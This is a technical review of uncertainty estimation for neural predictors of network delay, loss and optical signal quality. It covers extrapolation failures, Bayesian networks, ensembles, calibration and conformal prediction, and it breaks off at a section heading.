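# Uncertainty Estimation and Safe Operating Ranges for Neural Predictors in Communication Networks

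## Neural predictors in communication networks and how they go wrong

A neural predictor is a neural network that estimates something the operator of a communication network needs to know, such as packet delay, packet loss, future traffic, or whether a light signal will survive a long fibre route. Training adjusts the neural network's parameters until its outputs match a set of known examples. The trained model then returns a number for any input, even one unlike those examples, with no indication of how reliable the number is. To address this, engineers can attach an uncertainty estimate to each prediction, which is a number or interval indicating how far off the prediction may be. They can also test the model under controlled conditions to map its operating range, the set of input conditions (network size, traffic load, link speed and so on) within which the tests show that it meets a stated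 error limit.

### What operators predict, and what for

Neural predictors for wired networks mostly estimate delay, jitter, loss or throughput. Delay, or latency, is the time a packet takes to get from sender to receiver, jitter is the variation in that time, loss is the share of packets that never arrive, and throughput is the rate at which data gets through. Mobile operators also care about the radio link. Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*, reviewed 151 studies of mobile networks and counted 42 on capacity, 42 on latency, 38 on coverage and 29 on reliability. Operators also forecast traffic volume, which measures demand on the network rather than its performance. On optical links, the usual target is quality of transmission (QoT), a measure of how well a signal survives an optical path, which determines whether the path can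 carry traffic.

A prediction can go to a person or to a program. Suárez-Varela, Almasan and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks for Communication Networks*, call the first case open loop, where an engineer describes a change, such as a new routing or a link failure, and uses the predicted delays to decide what to do. In a closed loop, an optimisation program proposes configurations one at a time, using the predictor to estimate the performance of each, until it settles on one. Mobile networks have even tighter loops. Mehrnia and colleagues describe a controller that uses delay forecasts for each user to shift radio resources before that user's delay exceeds its limit.

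A digital twin combines both uses. It is a model of one particular network that operators keep up to date with measurements and use to test changes before making them. In *Digital Twin Network*, Almasan, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues (2022) expect operators to replay past failures on the twin, plan upgrades with it, and treat any mismatch between the twin and the network as a sign of trouble in the network. But a mismatch may just as well mean that the twin is wrong.

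Errors do more harm in a closed loop. An engineer may notice an absurd delay figure and question it, but a program that picks the lowest predicted delay out of a thousand candidates tends to choose configurations whose delay the model underestimates. Almasan and colleagues suggest running the chosen configuration through a lightweight emulator before applying it, which would catch some of these cases. Mehrnia and colleagues found that most studies only assess accuracy on recorded data and don't compare the harm that overestimates and underestimates do when a controller acts on them.

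### Why neural networks, and why trained offline

The older tools are formulas and simulators. The textbook chapter *Delay Models in Data Networks* splits the delay on each link into processing, queueing, transmission and propagation. Queueing delay is the hard part to predict because it depends on everyone else's traffic. Queueing theory gives formulas for it, but only under simplifying assumptions, and according to the chapter, these formulas sometimes cannot give accurate predictions. *From Simulation to Deep Learning* (Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 performance models for wired networks, singles out the usual assumption that packets arrive independently of one another. Real internet traffic comes in correlated bursts. Network calculus avoids such assumptions and proves worst-case bounds, but these tend to be very pessimistic or require a great deal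 of computation.

A packet-level simulator follows every packet through every queue, so the computation it needs grows with the amount of traffic. Güemes-Palau and colleagues say operators prefer this kind of simulator when the computation is manageable. Suárez-Varela and colleagues timed the simulator OMNeT++ against RouteNet, a neural predictor of flow delays, on a 50-node network. OMNeT++ took more than ten minutes per scenario, and RouteNet took 65 milliseconds. At those speeds, checking a thousand candidate configurations takes about a week with OMNeT++ and about a minute with RouteNet, so the simulator is too slow for closed-loop control.

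Training data is also hard to obtain. A model needs examples of link failures and heavy congestion to predict delay during them, and operators cannot cause these on a network that serves customers. Almasan and colleagues therefore expect the data to come from a testbed, a network of real devices kept apart from customers, supplemented by measurements from live networks. In practice, much of it comes from simulators, and more than half of the models in the survey by Güemes-Palau and colleagues were evaluated on simulated data. Suárez-Varela and colleagues also give a commercial reason for offline training. Operators test products at length before installing them, and a model that kept learning in service would no longer be the model that passed the tests.

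Graph neural networks have become common because a model trained on one network can work on another. They make up 17 of the 29 purely machine-learning models in the same survey. A graph neural network takes as input a set of items and the connections between them. In the simplest version, the items are routers and the connections are physical links. Each router has a state, a list of numbers that starts from known features such as buffer size. Rounds of message passing then update these states. In each round, a small neural network computes a message for each pair of neighbouring routers from their two states and the features of the link between them. Each router sums its incoming messages, and another small network combines the sum with the router's old state to produce a new one. Information travels one hop per round. After the last round, a final small network, the readout, turns the states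 into predictions. RouteNet applies the same method to a graph whose items are links and traffic flows, with each flow connected to the links on its route. This suits the problem because a flow's delay depends on how busy its links are, and how busy a link is depends on the flows that cross it.

The same small neural networks process every router, so the model can handle a graph of any size. A model trained on a small laboratory network can therefore run on a national one, or on a network far beyond anything in its training data, and its output will look the same as it does for familiar networks. RouteNet's error stayed under 3% on a topology absent from its training, but that topology had 17 nodes, which is between the 14 and 50 nodes of the two training networks. Suárez-Varela and colleagues list scaling to much larger networks as an open problem.

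### A good average and a wrong answer

A simple queue model shows how a predictor can pass its test and fail in deployment. In the M/M/1 queue, packets arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single link with an unlimited buffer sends them one at a time at an average rate μ, with exponentially distributed service times. The load is ρ = λ/μ. A packet spends an average time of 1/(μ − λ) in the system, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) mean service times. That is 2 mean service times at 50% load and 20 at 95% load.

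If a predictor's training data stops at 50% load, its predictions above that load depend on its design. For ReLU networks, a very common type built from piecewise linear functions, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves in the two-layer case that predictions outside the training range quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Suppose the line continues the queue's curve from the 50% point, where the curve has value 2 and slope 4. The line is then 2 + 4(ρ − ½) = 4ρ, and its relative error is 1 − 4ρ(1 − ρ) = (2ρ − 1)².

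| Load | True mean delay (service times) | Straight-line prediction | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 65% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 9% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 95% | 20.0 | 3.8 | 81% |

Suppose this model is tested on 100 cases, 98 at light load with an error of 2% and two at 95% load with an error of 81%. The average error is 3.6%, which looks fine on a data sheet, but at the evening peak the model predicts a delay of fewer than 4 service times where packets take 20. A routing program that relied on this prediction would send the link still more traffic. Mehrnia and colleagues similarly point out that a model can improve its root mean square error, a standard accuracy score, and still consistently underpredict the extremes, which makes it unsuitable for services with strict delay limits.

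Delay in a real network may not rise with load as it does in this queue. *M3Net* (2025), which introduces a graph neural network for predicting delay, jitter and loss, reports no correlation in its real-network data between delay and either the number of packets or the average bandwidth. One plausible reason is that the links had plenty of spare capacity. If so, a good score on such data does not show whether a model is accurate on the steep part of the curve. *M3Net* also reports that RouteNet-Fermi, a later version of RouteNet, predicted jitter and loss inaccurately when used unmodified. An operating range therefore applies to only one model and one predicted quantity, and a range for delay does not carry over to loss.

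### Distribution shift and two kinds of uncertainty

Distribution shift is a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the training data. A network whose traffic doubles over two years undergoes a shift, while one very unusual flow on an ordinary day is an out-of-distribution input without a shift. *One task to rule them all* (2025), a study of traffic classifiers, argues that some shift exists between any two independently collected datasets, even for the same task, so the practical question is how much shift a model tolerates.

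Mehrnia and colleagues consider distribution shift the main cause of failure in operational mobile networks. A model can fail on a new cell with different antennas and neighbours, on another operator's equipment and settings, or in a new frequency band where signals penetrate buildings differently. They recommend tests that hold out whole cells or regions. A random split of the records would leave near-copies of each test case in the training data and overstate the model's accuracy.

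The shift from simulation to reality seems to harm accuracy the most. *A 3GPP-Compliant Benchmark Dataset for RIS-Aided Beyond 5G Networks* (2026) covers radio links that use panels to steer reflected signals, and tests its models under four progressively harder shifts. All of the models lost accuracy, particularly when moving from simulated to real measurements. This weakness matters because many predictors learn from simulators. Shift can also happen gradually. Güemes-Palau and colleagues warn that many minor changes may reduce a model's accuracy without the operator noticing, unless someone keeps taking fresh measurements to check it.

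Uncertainty about a prediction has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the communication network itself, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more relevant data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but can remove the uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary.

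The queue has both kinds of uncertainty. Time in an M/M/1 queue follows an exponential distribution, so at 95% load the mean is 20 service times and about one packet in twenty takes 60 or more. Even a perfect model cannot predict from the load alone which packets those will be. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and the operator can reduce it only by changing the network, for instance by adding capacity. The gap between 3.8 and 20 is epistemic, and measurements at heavy load would close it.

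The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the operator measures. Mehrnia and colleagues report "conflicting samples" in mobile data, where identical radio measurements lead to different throughput, partly because of hidden effects of the scheduler, the software that shares out radio capacity. To a model without access to the scheduler, this variation is random. Adding the scheduler's state as an input removes some of the randomness, which fits Hüllermeier and Waegeman's general observation that an extra input can resolve uncertainty that no amount of further data would.

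They also split epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty and model uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty arises when there is too little data to find the best function the model's design allows. Model uncertainty arises because the design may not allow the right function at all. For example, a straight line cannot follow the queue's curve, however much data it gets. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review written for physicists, machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty in the trained parameters. An estimate based on that definition can miss errors caused by the wrong design.

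### The 2022 proposal

Suárez-Varela and colleagues, writing in *IEEE Network*, named uncertainty as one of the open obstacles to using neural predictors in real networks, because networks are critical infrastructure. They suggested three approaches. Explanation methods give a human-readable account of why a model produced its output. Bayesian neural networks return a probability distribution instead of a single value. Tests in controlled testbeds could determine safe operating ranges before deployment, such as a maximum network size or traffic load, and lead to certificates with "bounded confidence levels" inside those ranges. Almasan and colleagues, an overlapping group, warned in the same year that operators find it hard to trust overconfident neural networks.

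The following sections cover Bayesian and non-Bayesian uncertainty estimates and tested operating ranges. They do not cover explanations of a predictor's output, because these may help an engineer find a fault but do not estimate the size of the error.

The position article describes the certification idea in a few sentences and does not test it experimentally. A certificate for the toy queue would be easy to write. With an error limit of 10%, the straight-line model's range ends at a load of about 66%. A real network has many links and many conditions that matter jointly, and the article does not specify how many tests a certificate needs or what should happen when the network leaves the range. The conditions are also hard to choose. Two networks of the same size and load can have quite different delays if packets arrive in bursts in one and evenly in the other, so a certificate that mentions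 only size and load could cover a network on which the model fails. An uncertainty estimate on each prediction might reveal the failure if the model's inputs reflect the bursts.

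## Uncertainty estimates computed from the model itself

The running example is a predictor that takes the state of a network and returns the delay of one traffic flow in milliseconds. The easiest uncertainty estimates to obtain use only the trained model and its training data, so they don't require measuring the true delay while the predictor runs.

### Predicting a distribution

Engineers usually train a neural delay predictor by minimising the squared error between predicted and measured delays. *Real-Time Prediction of Delay Distribution in Service Systems using Mixture Density Networks* (2019) points out that a predictor trained this way approximates the average delay for each input. An average of 20 ms could describe a flow whose packets all take about 20 ms, or one in which nine packets in ten take 15 ms and the tenth takes 65 ms.

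A second output can carry the spread. The network then returns the mean μ and variance σ² of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and training minimises the negative log-likelihood, a score that is low when the predicted distribution gives the measured value a high probability. For one measured delay y, leaving out a constant, it is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose the network predicts a delay of 20 ms and the packet takes 26 ms. The loss is 18 if σ is 1 ms, 2.3 if σ is 6 ms and 2.6 if σ is 12 ms. It is lowest when σ equals the error, 6 ms. Over many examples, the network therefore learns to output the typical error for each kind of input without being given the true spread.

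One bell curve fits badly when delays come in clusters. On the 5G link that Mostafavi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Delay Forecasting in 5G Using Recurrent and Attention-Based Architectures*, measured, retransmissions made the delay jump by about 7.5 ms. They used a mixture density network, which outputs a weighted sum of bell curves:

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) N(y; mₖ(x), σₖ²(x))

The network outputs a weight, a mean and a spread for each of eight curves, or 24 values per predicted delay. A single run gives the whole delay distribution, including the probability that a packet misses its deadline. The extra outputs add almost no overhead, and the complete models had only 33,000 to 78,000 parameters.

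Their results also show why average error is a poor way to compare such models. Four models forecast up to 100 packets ahead over a link with frequent retransmissions, and all had a mean absolute error of 2.6 to 2.7 ms. Their likelihood scores differed clearly, because two of the models gave all future packets the same distribution while the other two adjusted it from packet to packet.

The predicted spread σ mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty. But it is a learned output, and nothing in the training makes it grow on unfamiliar inputs. The 5G data came from one 20-metre radio link in an underground hall without outside interference, so they cannot show how accurate the predicted distributions would be on another link.

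### Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout

Ordinary training finds one set of weights, the network's adjustable parameters. Many other sets would fit the data about as well and might give different predictions elsewhere. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights θ. It starts from a prior, a distribution that the engineer chooses in advance, and the training data D turn this into a posterior. The prediction averages over the posterior:

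p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network of useful size. Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate Gaussian for each weight. Training then adjusts a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. To make a prediction, the program runs the input through the network several times, drawing new weights each time. The average of the outputs is the predicted delay, and their spread estimates epistemic uncertainty.

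The main drawback is the time the repeated runs take. With 30 draws run one after another, checking a thousand candidate configurations with RouteNet would take about half an hour instead of about a minute.

Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (2026), tried a Bayesian network on a related problem, predicting how much memory bandwidth a server will use. Each run took 600 ms on a graphics processor for a batch of 512 inputs, and repeating the runs until the spread of predictions settled took less than a minute. On server types from the training data, the average error was 8.7%, compared with 7.0% for an ordinary neural network, and the uncertainty estimate was 1.2 GB/s. On a new type with a different load pattern, the error was 47% and the estimate rose to 15.6 GB/s. They then trained a second network on fewer server types and tested it on two unseen types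 that resembled them. The errors were about 12% and the estimates only 1.9 and 3.4 GB/s, so a new server type did not always produce a high estimate. The result is encouraging, but a few server types are little evidence for setting an alarm threshold.

Monte Carlo dropout is a less computationally demanding approximation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input many times, with different neurons off each time. The spread of the predicted delays is the uncertainty estimate. A model that already uses dropout needs no retraining or extra storage. Mostafavi and colleagues trained with a dropout rate of 0.2, so their models could produce such an estimate without changes. The repeated runs still take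 time, and they all use variations of a single trained network.

### Ensembles and the split of the variance

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. Usually the members share one design and one dataset and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each member predicts the delay. The average of these predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and the disagreement among them is the uncertainty estimate. Five members need five times the training, storage and computation of a single model. As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes, running them in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation.

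If every member m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the total variance splits exactly into two parts. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, write it as

σ² = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ)²

where M is the number of members and μ is the average of their means. The first term is the mean of the predicted variances and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the predicted means and estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table works through two inputs, assuming that every member predicts a noise of 3 ms (a variance of 9).

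| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted delays (ms) | 19, 20, 20, 21, 20 | 18, 20, 21, 19, 42 |
| Ensemble mean (ms) | 20 | 24 |
| Aleatoric variance | 9 | 9 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.4 | 82 |
| Standard deviation of the means (ms) | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| Total standard deviation (ms) | 3.1 | 9.5 |

For the familiar input, nearly all the uncertainty is noise, and more training data would hardly reduce it. For the unfamiliar input, 90% of the variance is epistemic. The 24 ms mean would be close to a member's prediction only by coincidence, so the operator should treat it as a warning rather than a forecast.

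One ensemble member caused that alarm. Without its prediction of 42 ms, the standard deviation is 1.1 ms and the input looks almost familiar. If one training run in five produces a member that reacts this way, about a third of five-member ensembles will contain no such member (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so small ensembles give unstable uncertainty estimates.

Ensembles can still detect problems that a single model misses. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three networks on brain-tumour scans. The disagreement among them rose when the images were corrupted, while the confidence of a single network did not. The disagreement was small in absolute terms, so it would have been hard to choose a fixed alarm level. Later sections cover ensembles that trigger a switch to a fallback and ensembles that a verifier compares.

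Some methods build an ensemble without training several full copies of a network. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, combines snapshots of one network from different moments in its training. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes another design, by Kellner and Ceriotti, in which several small output layers share one large network and recover much of the full ensemble's uncertainty signal. Members that share most of their parameters probably make more of the same mistakes.

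### Distance from the training data

Neither dropout nor an ensemble compares a new input with the training data. Distance scores do. The engineer stores the mean m and covariance matrix S of the training inputs, and for each new input x the program computes, for instance, the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations an input is from the centre of the training data, correcting for correlations between features. An input with high load and very few packets can therefore be far from the centre even if each value is ordinary by itself. Other versions measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or use the activations of an internal layer instead of the raw inputs.

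Distance scores need no extra training and can be very fast to compute. Gohil and colleagues found them to be the only workable option for a storage task with a time budget of microseconds. However, a distance score is not in milliseconds and does not measure error. If the training loads for the queue in the previous section average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a load of 95% is 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the straight-line predictor is wrong by 81%. A load of 65% is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the error is only 9%. A distance score also does not reflect anything the inputs leave out, such as bursts when the model receives only average load.

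In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that many distance scores computed inside image classifiers mostly repeat information in the classifier's confidence. They got additional information from the part of the internal representation that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. A detector that adds this part matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 shifted test conditions.

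### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its predictions turn out right. For a delay predictor, engineers test this by measuring coverage, the fraction of measured delays that fall inside the predicted intervals. The intervals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the predicted distributions should contain 80% of the measured delays. If they contain only 70%, they are too narrow and the model is overconfident. Repeating the test at many levels gives a curve of actual against stated coverage, and the area between the curve and the diagonal is a single calibration score.

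Mostafavi and colleagues ran this test on their 5G models at a horizon of 50 packets. The models with the best likelihood scores tended to produce intervals that were too wide. Intervals that are too wide are safer than ones that are too narrow, but they waste capacity if the operator reserves resources for delays that rarely occur.

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, so a calibration test groups its predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a classifier judges whether 100 optical paths can carry traffic. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 54 are right (90%), and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 28 are right (70%). The expected calibration error weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by the group's share of the predictions, so here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points.

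A predictor can have a good calibration score without being useful. Vieira and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the input and always outputs the same distribution. On one classification dataset, its calibration error was zero to three decimals, against 0.08 for a much more informative graph neural network. Rabanser shows that calibration alone does not fix a model's ranking of its predictions by reliability, which an operator needs in order to reject the worst ones. Calibration is also averaged over all cases. In the earlier test of the queue model, with 98 cases at light load and two at heavy load, intervals that contain all the light cases and miss both heavy ones have 98% coverage. Conformal prediction, which the next section explains, uses held-out errors to correct the width of the intervals.

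### Why ReLU classifiers can miss far-away inputs

In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà proved that a family of these estimates stops changing as an input moves far from the training data. The proof covers classifiers made of linear layers with ReLU functions between them (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). A final softmax step turns the class scores z into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Ulmer and Cinà take an input and multiply one feature by an ever larger factor, keeping the other features fixed. A reliable uncertainty estimate should keep rising as the factor grows.

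A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Inside a region, each ReLU stays either on or off, so the network computes a linear function, z = Vx + a. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must end up in one that extends to infinity and stay there.

In that last region, each entry of the matrix V is the rate at which one class score changes with one feature. The proof assumes that V has no zero entries, so every score goes to plus or minus infinity as a feature grows. The softmax saturates, and further changes to the input have a vanishing effect on the probabilities. If the growing feature also changes each class score at a different rate, the probability of one class approaches 1.

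With an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, each network has its own regions and its own V, and the assumption has to hold for all of them. Each network's probabilities settle, so anything computed from them settles too. The theorem covers four such scores:

- the highest class probability;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely;
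- the mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, and plays the role of the epistemic term for classifiers.

In optical networks, raising a signal's launch power improves its quality at the end of a fibre route up to a point, after which the fibre distorts it. A classifier trained only at low powers may learn to score "works" above "fails" by 4(P − 1), where P is the power in milliwatts. Its confidence that the path works is then 50% at 1 mW, 98% at 2 mW and practically 100% at 10 mW, where the signal may well be unusable.

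If four of five ensemble members settle on "works" and one on "fails", the variance score stays at 0.16 however far the input moves. If all five settle on the same class, the score is zero. A score of 0.16 would raise an alarm, but a familiar input near the boundary between the classes can get the same score.

The theorem describes a limit, so it does not establish how soon a detector fails, and some inputs, such as link load, can never go to infinity. It varies one feature at a time and does not cover categorical features, such as scheduler type. The condition on V fails where a boundary between classes runs parallel to the growing feature, as it did for about 6% of the points in the synthetic example that Ulmer and Cinà plotted. In the same example, an ensemble trained to make its members differ also avoided the large regions of constant uncertainty. The proof does not cover distance or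 density scores, which do not depend on the softmax, and Ulmer and Cinà suggest both as ways forward.

In regression tasks such as delay prediction, the disagreement between ensemble members grows with distance from the training data, but it can grow much too slowly. Without a softmax, each member continues as a straight line, and lines with different slopes move apart. For example, if five straight-line models of the queue agree at 50% load and have slopes evenly spaced from 3.6 to 4.4, then at 95% load they predict delays between 3.6 and 4.0 service times, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The true delay is 20 service times. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) reports the same pattern in networks that predict the energy of carbon structures. Under strong compression or stretching, the predictions drifted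 away from the reference values, and in many cases the spread did not grow as fast as the error.

### When the members agree and are wrong

The five lines fail because they share an error. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, explains this with bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training runs, and variance is the scatter between runs. Disagreement between the lines measures only variance. *Position* adds that an ensemble with a shared bias can also overstate aleatoric uncertainty. The loss function above fits σ to the size of the error whatever its cause, so a systematic error in the training range looks like noise in the network. An operator might then add capacity to a link instead of improving the model's design.

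*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts half of this argument, proving that the spread of a calibrated model cannot reveal bias. It argues that the model's uncertainty estimates can still be trusted for inputs where their epistemic part is calibrated. This is a fair defence inside a tested range, but checking that calibration requires measured outcomes near the input, and the operator has none for an unfamiliar input.

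Members of graph neural network ensembles seem especially prone to agreeing with each other. Vieira and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on eight graph datasets. One dataset resembles delay prediction because the models estimate traffic speeds at unmeasured points of a road network. On this dataset, the ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 2.39 (lower is better), far worse than the 1.37 of the baseline that ignores the input, even though the ensemble predicted speeds more accurately. A Bayesian version of the same network scored 1.32. A Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured points, scored 0.98, although the smooth road data suit it particularly well.

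The ensembles beat the baseline on the other datasets but were barely better than a single network. They raised the probability of the correct answer by under 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression, compared with roughly 20% in image tasks. When the researchers tested on deliberately different parts of two graphs, the errors grew and the gain stayed below 3%.

Their explanation is that message passing makes neighbouring predictions similar. They measure roughness by the energy E(z) = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², summed over connected pairs of nodes. If all members fit the measured nodes exactly, the variance between members, added up over all nodes, obeys

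V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is a limit on the members' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy that fits the measurements, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to measured ones. Suppose three routers are in a row and the two at the ends have measured delays of 10 and 14 ms. The smoothest value for the middle router is 12 ms, which gives E_min = 2² + 2² = 8, and λ is 2. If ρ is 9, the members' variance at the middle router is at most (9 − 8)/2 = 0.5, a standard deviation of about 0.7 ms. The members would still predict about 12 ms even if the real delay there were 40 ms.

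The bound applies to unmeasured nodes in a partly measured graph, whereas a predictor like RouteNet often runs on a network that was not in its training data. The experiments did not include a delay predictor, but they found the same agreement on molecules, where each prediction concerns a whole new graph. Before relying on an ensemble of graph neural networks, an operator should therefore check on a testbed whether its members disagree when its predictions are wrong.

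The error rate of unanimous models depends heavily on how the test data differ from the training data. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports results for three models that diagnose faults in machine bearings from sensor data, tested on an operating condition that was missing from the training data. All three agreed on 1,655 of 5,859 cases, and 28.7% of those answers were wrong. Where only two agreed, 72.9% were wrong. Disagreement was thus a useful warning, but rejecting every split decision would have removed 72% of the cases along with about 86% of the errors.

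The largest measurement is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

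Random picking is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore used a baseline that keeps each model's own preferences among the wrong options. On a small set of 46 questions, agreement still exceeded this baseline, significantly so in two of three comparisons. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defends agreement as a check and finds that it can outperform models trained to grade reasoning. The check fails when the whole panel is wrong in the same way. This appeared to happen on six questions, but on two of them the panel was correct and the grading had missed it. Members of an ordinary ensemble share both design and data, so they are even less likely to differ than models from separate companies.

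Training ensemble members on different data may help. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (Beck, Simko and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between disagreement and error when predicting molecular energies, but few cases of large error with low disagreement. Such cases became more common when the members' training sets overlapped. Another approach builds the ensemble around the model's known errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) does this for models too simple to fit the truth. The range spanned by 500 sampled models missed the true energy in only 2.1% of cases and the true force in 3.3%. For a delay predictor, the equivalent would be to train members on different networks or traffic patterns, or to include a member of a different kind, such as a queueing formula,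 whose predicted delay would at least curve upwards at 95% load.

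## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

The uncertainty estimates in the previous section come from the model or its training data, so they can miss an error that a whole ensemble shares. Conformal prediction instead measures the trained model's errors on cases that were not in the training data and uses them to set the width of future prediction intervals. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their research group developed the method in the 1990s. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) reports that it has become a mainstream way to quantify uncertainty in machine learning. A later section covers its use on optical paths and radio links.

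### The split conformal method

Split conformal prediction is the version that suits neural networks, because it trains the model only once. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, give the algorithm for predicting a number, such as a delay. The engineer first chooses a tolerable miss rate α, for example 0.1 for 90% coverage. The steps are:

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data and hold out n other cases, the calibration set.
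2. Run the predictor on each calibration case and record the absolute error |y − ŷ|, where y is the measured value and ŷ the prediction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. For each new input, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest error sets the interval. If that error is 4 ms and the model predicts a delay of 20 ms, the interval runs from 16 to 24 ms.

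The calibration cases must be separate from the training data because a model fits its training data more closely than new data. Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from training errors can cover far fewer cases than they should. A subtler version of this mistake is to train two models and keep the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. This also removes the guarantee, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

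### Why the guarantee holds for any model

Conformal prediction guarantees that its interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Training ends before calibration starts, so the model is a fixed function, and its errors on the n + 1 exchangeable cases are also exchangeable. Leaving ties aside, the new case's error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new error is no larger than q, which happens when its rank is k or lower, with probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). In the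 example, the probability is 90/100.

None of these steps depends on the model being accurate. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are wide. Bellotti and Zhao therefore judge a conformal predictor by the size of its prediction sets, since the method already fixes the coverage. They still recommend measuring coverage on real data, because a programming error can invalidate the guarantee as easily as non-exchangeable data can.

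Network data can easily violate exchangeability. Suppose 5,000 calibration flows come from simulations of five networks and the operator uses the predictor on a sixth. Flows on the same network share links and traffic, so their errors tend to be similar, and a flow from the sixth network is not exchangeable with the calibration flows. For predicting the error on a new network, the 5,000 flows may be little more informative than five calibration cases. Five cases are too few even for 90% coverage, since k would be 6 but there are only five scores.

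### How many calibration cases

The interval is finite only if the rank k is at most n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. For 99% coverage with 98 calibration cases, k is ⌈99 × 0.99⌉ = 99, but there are only 98 errors. The algorithm must return an infinite interval, which contains the true value but is useless. With 99 cases, the largest error sets the interval. An operator who wants 99.999% coverage needs at least 99,999 calibration cases.

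Using more calibration cases than the minimum also helps, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. The intervals from any one set have a true coverage somewhat above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if the cases are independent, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so it tends to be closer to 90% when the number of cases n is larger.

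| Calibration cases | Rank for 90% | Standard deviation of coverage | Rank for 99% | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9.0 points | none (infinite interval) | – |
| 49 | 45 | 4.2 points | none (infinite interval) | – |
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 99 | 1.0 point |
| 999 | 900 | 0.9 points | 990 | 0.3 points |

With 99 calibration cases and the 90th smallest error, the intervals have a 46% chance of covering less than 90% of future cases. A higher rank reduces this risk but widens the intervals. With the 94th smallest error, the chance falls to about 6%.

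### An average over all cases

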